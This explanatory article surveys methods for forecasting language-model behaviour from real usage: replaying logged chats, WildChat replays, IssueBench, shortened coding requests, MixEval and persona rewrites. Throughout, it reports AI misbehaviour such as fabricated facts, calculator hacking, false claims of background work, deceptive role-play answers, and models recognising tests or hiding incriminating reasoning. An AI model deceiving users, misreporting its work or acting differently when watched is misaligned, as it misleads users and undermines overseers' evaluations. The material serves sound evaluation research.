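With rates per 100,000, the 21-fold error on calculator hacking counts for 73 points, while the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts counts for 105, because fabricated facts are much more common. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten the previous model's rates on average. The rule suits a reader who cares about the total number of bad replies, but someone worried about being badly surprised by any one behaviour would prefer to compare ratios.

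Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and it beat neither simple method convincingly. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results above come from this second set. At first, it clearly beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error in those estimates, which made them more accurate and weakened the result to p = 0.047. Because of this late correction, they do not present the final result as confirmation.

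### Changed traffic and an imperfect copy of the product

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's *own* conversations with GPT-5.4. If r(5.4→5.2) is its rate on replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, r(5.4→5.4) its rate on its own replayed conversations, and r(5.4) its rate in real use, then

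$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the error from changed traffic, since only the source of the conversations differs. The second is the error from the environment, since the only difference is between the simulation and the product. Suppose the three rates are 12, 10 and 20 per 100,000. The old traffic then raises the forecast by a factor of 1.2 and the environment halves it. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast at 60% of the realized rate.

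For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed that fault.

GPT-5.2's users were a usable stand-in for GPT-5.4's, despite the earlier worry, illustrated by the email-drafting models, that each model may attract its own mix of requests. The evidence covers only similar chatbots that followed each other within a few months. A model that can do something new will receive requests that no old log contains, and Williams and colleagues warn against extending their results to such a jump in capability. Even a factor of 2.5 could matter to someone deciding whether a rare but grave failure is acceptable.

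The logged messages should probably be as recent as possible. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of that variation, so the requests may have changed less than the rates did.

The replay covers only one reply. If the new model's answer would have led the person to ask something else, the simulation misses everything that would have followed. Williams and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with several simulated turns brought no meaningful improvement, but they give no figures.

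OpenAI now uses the method for releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations and forecast that disallowed content would stay about the same overall but that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It compared one simulation with another so that any bias shared by both would largely cancel. The median error from the environment had fallen to a factor of 1.2. The method's main advantage over an ordinary benchmark is that its forecasts can be checked, but OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

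Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a command may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them.

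OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, so the comparison may not hold for other programmers.

### WildChat in place of private logs

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a public collection of chats that users donated in return for free access. They drew 100,000 of its conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each. With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private traffic. Replaying WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

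That loss is surprisingly small given how unusual WildChat's users are. Some kinds of misbehaviour may depend more on the model than on who is asking. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis with two more models, reports that calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 appeared at similar rates in replayed WildChat conversations and in real use, although the original chats can't have contained it.

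Some errors were much larger than the average, though. Sheahan and Carroll needed a margin of about a factor of 11 in either direction to cover 95% of the WildChat forecasts. Errors for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such old, short chats give a model few chances to lie about finishing a long task.

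Researchers can also use a public log to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial high-stakes conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The rankings agreed this closely despite the very different prompt populations, perhaps because ordinary faults such as excessive compliance drive both scores. Sheahan and Carroll caution that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

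### When a model can recognise a test

Realistic prompts have another advantage if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The usual worry is that it behaves better in tests, and a developer releases it because of good behaviour that users won't see. In covering GPT-6 Astra's launch, the news site Transformer quoted the testing group Apollo as saying that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence about its alignment, given how often it recognised tests.

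Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests. In its reasoning, it often mentioned obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

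A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In real use, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being under evaluation in 0.018% of cases, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of tests designed to provoke misconduct. On this measure too, the replayed conversations stayed close to real use, within a factor of 2.6. The comparison shows that replay looks like real use to the model, but it doesn't measure how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

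In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that. They started with 371 role-play scenarios, each written so that the model could answer honestly or deceptively. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored how much each prompt resembled real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one, or the original if no rewrite beat it. Six models then answered both the original prompts and the selected ones.

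Deceptive answers fell by 25.5 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by nearly 13 points. The effect ranged from 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B to under 3 for the smaller of two open OpenAI models. The models therefore behaved worse on the prompts that looked like tests, although the usual worry is that models behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

The rewriting often changed the task as well as its appearance. One original prompt has the model play an employee who wants to avoid blame for a missed deadline and whose manager asks what happened. Claude Opus 4.1 invented technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell their manager, and Claude advised honesty. Lying in character is a different act from advising a real person to lie, so the two prompts differ in meaning and should count as separate items.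 Much of the 25-point fall could come from this change. The rewriting also made the prompts only slightly more realistic by the probe's measure. The share above its threshold for real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so the probe still classified nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests.

It is also unclear what such probes detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and casual chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. She trained a probe in this way on Llama-3.1-8B and then gave it prompts in which format and purpose no longer went together:

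| Prompt | Labelled a test by the usual probe | Labelled a test by a probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test question in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompt in casual form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request in casual form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real request in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected benchmark format. Similar probes, including the one Xiong and colleagues used, may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The second probe's success is harder to interpret because its casual test prompts were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and it may have learned to detect that collection. Devbunova studied one small model and does not claim that models can't recognise tests.

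If benchmark format changes a model's behaviour, prompts in that format give the wrong forecast of its behaviour in use, whether the model has recognised a test or is merely reacting to the layout. Replay keeps the wording and format that people used, so the evaluator doesn't have to know which features the model responds to. Someone who rewrites a benchmark to look natural changes only the features they think of, and may miss others that affect the model's behaviour.

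### Rates of behaviour and right answers

Deployment simulation is much better suited to measuring rates of misbehaviour than accuracy, because users' requests don't come with correct answers, but a grader can often recognise misbehaviour from the transcript alone. For example, if a model claims to be working in the background when it can't, the claim is false whatever the user asked. Even the category "fabricated facts" needs no reference answer, because it covers replies that present something as true when the model's private reasoning indicates that it isn't. A reply that wrongly says Venus has the shortest year would not be counted if nothing in the model's reasoning indicated that this was false.

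Some of the rates therefore depend on how much a model reveals in its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a lower rate of fabricated facts could mean that Astra fabricates less or that its fabrications are harder to detect.

The after-release check can't expose a mistake that the grader makes consistently, because the same grader measures the rates before and after release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader also wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. The measured rate is then about 20 per 100,000 both times, so the forecast looks accurate even though it is twice the true rate.

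Measuring rare behaviour also requires very large samples, as with the self-harm messages in WildChat. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Automatic grading makes such large samples practical, but developers still need deliberately difficult prompts to test for the rarest dangers.

Accuracy has the opposite requirements. A few hundred independent prompts would give a usable estimate, but someone has to determine the right answer to each. For the short bug request, they have to find out whether the user wanted 0 or an error message. The user's next message may show which, but it may also be a reaction to the old model's repair. "Thanks, that works" shows that the old reply was acceptable, but not whether a different reply from the new model would have been.

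## Building test prompts from patterns in real requests

Logged requests rarely come with a correct answer, so several research groups have tried to combine logs with benchmarks. They use items they can score and copy some pattern from real requests, such as the templates people use, the details they leave out or the topics they ask about.

Suppose p(j,f) is the share of real requests that pose item j in form f, and s(j,f) is the model's success rate on them. The usage-weighted mean is

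$$\sum_j\sum_f p(j,f)\,s(j,f).$$

An evaluator who takes the items from one place and the forms from another calculates something else:

$$\sum_j\sum_f a(j)\,b(f)\,s(j,f),$$

where a(j) is the weight of an item and b(f) the weight of a form. The two means agree if both sets of weights match real use and people's choice of form doesn't depend on the item.

### Templates for writing about politics

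*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models take sides when people ask them to write about political issues. A request for a blog post about AI regulation has no right answer, but a grader can judge whether the post favours regulation, and can do the same for any text on any issue. Both the issues and the wording of its prompts come from real chats.

They began with the first message of every conversation in five collections, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and narrowed them down:

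| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| First messages in the five collections | 1,773,968 |
| In English, 10 to 1,000 characters long, without duplicates, programming or known spam | 408,410 |
| Related to a political issue, according to a language model | 32,134 |
| Asking for a piece of writing, according to a language model | about 8,700 |
| Templates that annotators made from these requests | 5,362 |
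| Unique templates | 3,916 |

Four graduate students made the templates by hand. They replaced the issue with a slot, removed anything that favoured one side, and kept everything else, including spelling mistakes. For example, "write me a positive poeem about trump getting indicted using the line fat donald" became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Another template asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap". A language model told to paraphrase a benchmark instruction would be unlikely to produce either template.

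To find the issues, the researchers grouped the 32,134 political messages into clusters, discarded some, such as those made up of spam or very toxic requests, and took one issue from each of the remaining 212. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining the 3,916 templates with the 212 issues in all three framings gives 2,490,576 prompts.

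### What removing duplicates does to the weights

Suppose people send ten requests to write about some issue. Six are identical requests for an essay, and the other four ask for a rap, a poem, a speech and a story. A model writes in favour of the issue in 20% of essays and 80% of the other texts. Over the ten requests, it writes in favour 44% of the time. If an evaluator deletes the five duplicate essay requests and weights the remaining five templates equally, the figure rises to 68%.

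Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its replies take the same stance. In this example, deleting the duplicates would make the model appear to have a clear tendency that it doesn't have in use.

Removing exact copies of templates cut the researchers' list from 5,362 to 3,916, a reduction of 27%. Each remaining template had at least one of the 5,362 original entries, so weighting the templates equally moved at most 27% of the total weight, and no stance's share of the replies can have changed by more than 27 percentage points. For the experiments, the researchers also removed templates that differed only slightly, which left 2,475, and drew 1,000 of these at random. Up to 54% of the weight could therefore have moved before the random draw. Neither limit includes the effect of deleting identical messages at the start, which may have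 been larger.

Common kinds of request keep some of their extra weight after duplicate templates are removed. People ask for essays in many different words, for example, so "essay" still appears in many templates. The most standard requests lose the most weight because people are most likely to word them identically.

Removing duplicates made sense because many of them don't reflect common use. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 4,915 messages mention "hydrometry", and 94 of the 396 clusters of political messages were spam, made up of nearly identical prompts from a single collection. Raw counts would have given a few automated senders a large share of the average. It would be better to weight each request by the number of different people who sent it, which an evaluator could approximate with the IP addresses in WildChat. Röttger and colleagues recorded how often each message was duplicated when they first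 removed copies, so they could restore part of the lost information.

*IssueBench* takes its wording from real users, but its weights don't reflect how often they use it, partly because it combines every template with every issue. The clusters behind the issues contained between 15 and 540 messages, yet each issue has the same weight of 1/212. A chaotic rap about domestic violence also counts as much as an essay about it, although far fewer people presumably want the rap.

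The experiments tested eight models that were current in November 2024. Each model answered every prompt five times, and Llama-3.1-70B classified the replies on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. With the neutral framing, every model had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those it leaned for or against instead of staying neutral. For 20 issues, the researchers also had the votes of visitors to an American political website. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of these.

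Many of these results would probably still hold under usage weights. Replies about domestic violence were almost all negative, so no plausible weights would remove that tendency. But a stance that appeared in 52% of replies could easily fall below half. The models were also very similar on most issues, so new weights would tend to move them all in the same direction. These results don't show whether newer models have the same tendencies.

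### Requests for code with the details left out

For programming tasks, Kim and colleagues copied the information people include in their requests rather than their exact words. They took their items from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which give a coding agent a real software project and a description of a fault or missing feature, then test the agent's changes to the code. The descriptions come largely from issue reports on the code-sharing site GitHub.

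The patterns come from 718 opening requests in SWE-chat, 427 to fix a bug and 291 to add a feature. GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each request into categories. The categories for a bug are the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment and anything else, such as a link. The categories for a feature are the request itself, the motivation and anything else. The earlier message "this crashes on empty input, fix it" contains only the problem, while the complete report on the same bug contains every category except "anything else".

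| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark tasks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bugs) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bugs) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Software environment (bugs) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

In 88% of the real requests, users stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, and at most added information from the "anything else" category. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark tasks. The real requests were mostly casual (87%), while the benchmark descriptions were mostly formal (94%).

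The researchers then built several versions of each benchmark task:

1. GPT-5.4 assigned each sentence of the original description to a category without rewriting it.
2. They kept only tasks with text in every category, so that they could add or remove any of them. For 101 bugs that lacked only the environment, they took it from the software in which the tests run.
3. GPT-5.4 rewrote the text in the style most common in SWE-chat, leaving code, error messages and file names unchanged.
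4. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked the results, and the researchers discarded tasks with serious errors.

This left 381 *task families*, each with one set of tests and many possible descriptions. The main test uses one short description from each family. About three quarters of these descriptions state only the problem or the feature, and the rest add something from the "anything else" category, which roughly matches the proportions in SWE-chat.

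### How much the scores fell

Seven models attempted every task three times with the original description and three times with the short one. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Short, casual request | Change | Change, bugs | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
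| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average. Bugs make up 59% of SWE-chat's 718 real requests but only half of the 381 tasks. If the tasks were weighted to match the real requests, the average drop would be about 6.9 points, and the models would rank in the same order.

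The evidence for the change in ranking that Kim and colleagues emphasize is thin. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second by overtaking two models that had been at most about a point ahead of it, and the other models kept their order. It leads Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point on the short requests. The researchers report a significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and Qwen (p = 0.04) when a task counts as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeeded, but the shift in the plain averages is 1.5 points. They also selected this pair from 21 possible pairs, and one such p-value is quite likely to occur by chance among 21 comparisons. The practical advice still holds because MiMo V2.5 Pro costs 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus costs 16.1 cents, so a buyer with users like these has little reason to pay for the more expensive model.

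### Which details matter

Further tests with four of the models removed one category at a time. On bugs, removing the "anything else" category, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered the success rate by 1.8 points in total. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points, with a significant loss for all four models. On features, removing the motivation lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average, but this effect is much less certain because most of it came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points.

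Style alone made little difference. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions casually but kept all the information, the average success rate didn't change on bugs and fell by 1.8 points on features. None of the eight comparisons was significant, but the tests were too small to rule out a moderate effect. For example, the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro on features runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

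Advising users to say what the program should do instead of what it does now is sensible, but part of the 8-point loss may come from the tests. SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each description, specifying the behaviour that its tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before sorting the sentences into categories. For bugs, many of the requirements probably ended up under desired behaviour and were cut from the short version, while the tests stayed the same. A reasonable repair can then fail the tests, as with the empty-list bug. Measuring how often this happens would require reading a sample of the failed repairs and judging whether they suit the short request.

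### Whose requests the short versions resemble

The test covers a narrow part of what programmers ask for. Kim and colleagues took the first request of each session and kept only those that asked for new code or for help with a fault. That left 27% of the sessions, even before they removed text that users hadn't written. Baumann and colleagues, who collected SWE-chat, report that its users most often want to understand existing code and that they object to the agent's work in nearly half of turns. The test includes neither of these behaviors because it has only one message and one final result.

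Other programmers make a different mix of requests. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions in programming tools made by their employer, JetBrains. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of users' messages and new features 18.9%. In the third of sessions with three or more user messages, the mix differed visibly from that in SWE-chat, where planning and requests to run something dominate.

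Prompt length also differs between logs. The short versions average 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 of real requests in SWE-chat, and Kim and colleagues take this as support for their realism. First messages in the JetBrains sessions average about 31 words, or perhaps 200 characters. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the JetBrains average includes questions and other brief messages. Even so, a benchmark that matches the average length in one log can have much longer prompts than users of another product write.

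Slinko and colleagues also tested the effect of users revealing their requirements gradually. They split the descriptions of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three successive messages and kept the original tests. This roughly doubled the cost, but the success rates of the four models they tested didn't change in any consistent direction. The models still received every requirement eventually, so this result doesn't conflict with the losses seen when information is never provided. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated developer reveals the requirements of 75 tasks in response to what the agent does. This is closer to a real session, but it depends on how realistic the simulation is.

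Any such benchmark needs a way to score each request, which limits how closely it can follow a log. Slinko and colleagues added questions with checkable answers about the project's code to bring the mix of messages closer to that in the longer JetBrains sessions. They had no comparable way to check a plan or a code review automatically, so their benchmark leaves out those requests, however often users make them.

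Kim and colleagues also gave every task the same style: casual, imperative, confident and not in the first person. Each of these traits is the most common choice on its own, but only 51.3% of the real requests were imperative. The benchmark's style therefore matches at most about half of the requests it imitates, and fewer if some imperative requests are hesitant or formal. Style had a small effect in their tests, so this mismatch probably changes the average very little. But those tests compared only the original descriptions with this one style, so they don't measure how a model handles a hesitant question.

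The fall would probably be smaller across the two benchmarks as a whole. The 381 tasks tested, out of 1,229, were chosen because their descriptions had text in every category, so they had the most information to remove. About a quarter of all the bug descriptions in the two benchmarks never stated the desired behaviour, so cutting them down to the problem would remove less. If stating the desired behaviour adds 8 points wherever it appears, removing it would lower the average over all the bugs by about 6 points. The selected tasks were also harder. With the original descriptions, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them and 63.0% of the rest.

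A language model rewrote the text, so no user wrote the final wording. In blind comparisons, human judges usually found the rewritten versions more casual (82%) and more imperative (97%) than the text before rewriting. This confirms that the rewriting produced the style the researchers asked for, but a casual command can still look artificial. A stricter test would mix the rewritten versions with real requests and ask programmers to pick out the real ones.

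The seven models don't include the strongest available when the study appeared, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A stronger model may be better at inferring the desired behaviour from the surrounding code, and so lose less.

### Topics taken from the web

An evaluator can also leave the benchmark questions as they are and copy only the mix of topics in real requests. For *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find questions and requests in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and collected about two million of them. They converted these queries and the questions from 18 existing benchmarks into lists of numbers that represent their content. For each query in a sample, they selected the most similar benchmark question, along with its known answer. The resulting test has 4,000 questions, with 31.2% from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 21.4%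 from MMLU.

If people often ask about sport, questions about sport should appear often, so the method keeps some of the frequencies that *IssueBench* loses. But it matches every query to a benchmark item, even when the match is poor. A request for a birthday poem might be matched to a trivia question about birthdays, because the benchmarks contain no items that ask for a poem. Common Crawl also contains what people publish on web pages, which may differ from what they type privately to a chatbot.

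Ni and colleagues checked *MixEval*'s rankings against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better reply. The Spearman correlation was 0.93 for the full test and 0.96 for a harder selection of 1,000 questions. The correlation was lower for a test with the same number of questions from every benchmark, and for one that kept *MixEval*'s share for each benchmark but drew the questions at random. The choice of individual questions therefore mattered more than each benchmark's share.

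It is less clear that matching the topics of real queries produced the agreement. GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics, had a correlation of 0.78 by itself, while BoolQ, whose questions come from Google searches, had a correlation of 0.37. Ni and colleagues conclude that question difficulty and other features also matter. They also found that Chatbot Arena's users ask more technical questions than people on the web do. Close agreement with those users' votes is therefore weak evidence that the test represents the wider public.

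### What each method keeps

The three methods copy different things from real requests, and the rest comes from the benchmark or the researchers' design.

| Method | Wording | Information content | Topic | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Users' own, except for the issue and any slant | Mostly kept, apart from details tied to the original issue | Issues from real chats | Lost for identical requests and for issues, partly kept for kinds of text |
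| Kim and colleagues | A model's, in one common style | The kinds of detail users include, with the benchmark's facts | The benchmark's | Kept for the two most common patterns of information |
| Ni and colleagues | The benchmark's | The benchmark's | Close to that of web queries | Roughly kept for topics |

All three lose the correlation between what people want and how they ask for it. Suppose half of all programming tasks are easy and half are hard. Short requests succeed 80% of the time on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, while detailed requests succeed 85% and 50% of the time. Half of all requests are short. If an evaluator assigns the two forms to tasks at random, the average success rate is about 59%. But if people write short requests for easy tasks and detailed requests for hard ones, their actual success rate is (80% + 50%)/2 = 65%. The evaluator's figure is about 6 points too low,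 even though the tasks and the share of short requests are both right.

For programming, the logs contain some of the evidence needed to correct this. An evaluator could use SWE-chat to check whether people write more when the resulting code change is large. If they do, short descriptions should go mainly to benchmark tasks that need small changes.

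## Personas and simulated users in place of real ones

A usage log rarely shows how wording alone affects a model, because each request comes with its own task, and people may word easy and hard tasks differently. Kim and colleagues make this point about benchmarks built from real coding sessions, and add that one of them, from the makers of the programming tool Cursor, is not public. StudentEval avoided this problem by having many beginners describe the same function, but it needed 80 students to cover 48 short problems.

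Many evaluators therefore have a language model imitate users. The model can rewrite a test prompt the way different people might phrase it, or play a customer through a whole conversation. This is cheap, works on any test item and needs no private data. But the prompts depend on how the model portrays users, so evaluators have to compare them with what real users do.

### Twelve hundred personas

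Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, built their imitation users from *personas*, which are descriptions of a person in one to three sentences. The procedure had five steps:

1. Choose 100 base personas from PersonaHub, a large public collection. The researchers drew one at random, then kept adding the persona whose description contributed the most new sequences of text. The set includes a competitive cup stacker and a sound engineer who records raccoons.
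2. Make 12 versions of each by adding one attribute at a time: a native language (Chinese, English or Spanish), a gender or sexual identity (male, female or LGBTQ+), a level of education (less than high school, high school or college) or an age (teenager, adult or elderly).
3. Tell a language model that it is this person, and have it put the text of each test item in its own words. It must keep the key information, add nothing, and refuse if it can't do the job.
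4. Have a model check whether the rewritten text still entails the correct answers, and discard the text if fewer than 75% of its questions pass.
5. Correct for difficulty. The rewriter refused 21% of the items in one benchmark and 10% in another, and hard items may drop out more often than easy ones. The researchers sorted the original items into ten groups by how well the models did on them, and gave each group its original share of the average, which is the reweighting described earlier.

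Ten open-weight models with 1 to 109 billion parameters were then tested on three benchmarks: CoQA, which has questions about a passage; CosmosQA, which has multiple-choice questions that need common sense; and DS-1000, which has data science programming problems. For the baseline, the same rewriter put the prompts into Standard American English, so that damage from rewriting itself would not count as an effect of style.

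| Test | Spread across personas, lowest and highest of the ten models | Gap between best and worst quarter of personas | Qwen-3-32B, best and worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 27% to 55% | 20% | 0.14 and 0.12 (similarity to the reference answer) |
| CosmosQA | 9% to 46% | 11% | 0.78 and 0.73 (accuracy) |
| DS-1000 | 43% to 80% | 28% | 0.18 and 0.12 (accuracy) |

Truong and colleagues describe the gaps in the third column as percentage points, but the figure they cite plots relative changes, which make the effects look larger than they are. On DS-1000, for example, Qwen-3-32B loses a third of its score, but that is only six points.

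The spread also compares extremes among 1,200 results, which chance alone will push apart. Suppose a model solves 15% of 900 problems. That score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the highest and lowest of 1,200 such scores would lie about 8 points apart, or half the score itself, even if no persona had any effect. (Every persona faces the same problems, which removes some of this noise, so 8 points is an upper limit.)

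Personas do have a real effect, because different models tend to do badly on the same ones. Between pairs of models, the scores for individual personas had an average correlation of 0.84 on CoQA and 0.44 on DS-1000. The average was 0.07 on CosmosQA, so there is little sign that any style is hard for models in general on that dataset.

Ten personas did badly with all ten models on CoQA, and three did on DS-1000. Fourteen were in the lowest quarter for at least six models on all three tests. In the published list of these fourteen, eight have less than a high-school education and five are elderly, though the paper's text gives these numbers as nine and four. On CoQA, the low-scoring personas' texts were at about an eighth-grade reading level and contained more hedging than the high-scoring personas' texts, which were at an eleventh- or twelfth-grade level.

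If the same styles are hard for most models, changing the mix of styles should change mean scores more than rankings. Most of the ten models did move by only one or two places. Truong and colleagues also simulated the public DS-1000 leaderboard, where a model could fall 19 places or rise 14, but they changed the style for one model at a time and kept the other models' scores fixed. Rankings would probably change much less if every model were given the same rewritten prompts.

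### An average over personas has no population shares

The researchers chose personas that differ from each other as much as possible. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it also means that the average doesn't describe any group of users. Each attribute value appears in one twelfth of the personas, so elderly people and native speakers of Chinese each have 8.3% of the weight. A fifth attribute with three values would have reduced each share to 6.7%. When some rewrites fail the check, the averaging method gives more weight to the personas whose rewrites pass, regardless of how many such people use a model.

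Truong and colleagues also caution that the personas are "not meant to represent how specific demographic groups write in the real world", and that their analysis concerns how models respond to the models' own assumptions about language. They recommend using text from real people wherever possible. The low scores for personas without a high-school education therefore show that models do badly on what Gemma-3-27B or Qwen-3-32B writes when told to be such a person, which doesn't establish that models serve such people badly.

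One published rewrite turns a polished story about a neighbour who brings soup into a text in which the neighbour's daughter "talks English good". Someone who left school early might write like that, or might write a short question in correct English.

### Why one study found large style effects and another small ones

In Kim and colleagues' tests, a casual style cost at most 1.8 points on average when all the information stayed intact. Some of the contrast with the persona study comes from what each one compares. Kim and colleagues compared the original descriptions with a single common style, while Truong and colleagues compared the best and worst of 1,200. Several other differences could matter too:

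- **Tasks.** In CoQA the passage is the only source of the answer. A coding agent can open the project's files and run the program, so an awkward sentence costs it less.
- **Models.** Kim and colleagues tested recent models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Most of Truong and colleagues' models were older or smaller. But size alone gave no protection, since two of the largest, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, varied by more than 45% on CoQA, while the much smaller Phi-4 was stable on every test.
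- **Scoring.** Qwen-3-32B's similarity score of 0.14 on short questions about a passage suggests a poor measure of correctness. A right answer in a full sentence can look unlike a reference answer of two words, so some of the variation may come from the form of the replies.
- **Lost information.** The persona rewrites are free paraphrases, whereas Kim and colleagues kept technical details word for word.
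- **Unnatural rewriting.** A model that exaggerates a persona may produce text that is harder to follow than anything a real person with those attributes would send.

Of these, lost information and scoring on CoQA seem the most likely to matter. In the soup story, the original says that the daughter, Nicole, bought the house last October and is now in Shanghai. The rewrite leaves out her name and replaces last October with "a while back" and Shanghai with China. CoQA has between 10 and 25 questions about each passage, and a question about the month or the city would now have no answer. Under the 75% rule, up to a quarter of a passage's questions can fail the check and still stay in the test.

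Truong and colleagues reply that their results hardly changed when they kept only the questions that passed the checks, and that the models could confirm that the answers were present in texts where they had failed to answer correctly. But Gemma-3-27B, which did the checks used for the published figures, accepted 13% of deliberately wrong answers in a trial, and confirming an answer is easier than finding it. The researchers also report that scores usually fell further when they added rewrites on which two checkers disagreed, and conclude that the true effect of style is larger than their estimate. But scores would also be expected to fall if the disputed rewrites had lost information.

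Running the same models on both kinds of task, and having people list the facts each rewrite keeps, would settle much of this. Until then, Kim and colleagues' result is the better guide to casual requests for code, because they held the information constant more strictly. It is weak evidence about questions whose answer depends on a single passage.

### People in the simulated customer's place

Simulating a user for a whole conversation is harder than rewriting one prompt, because the simulated user has to respond to what the agent says. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model gets written instructions to play a customer who, for example, wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's or airline's database in the right state and gives the customer the required information. Two studies from 2026 replaced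 the simulated customer with people and kept the agent the same.

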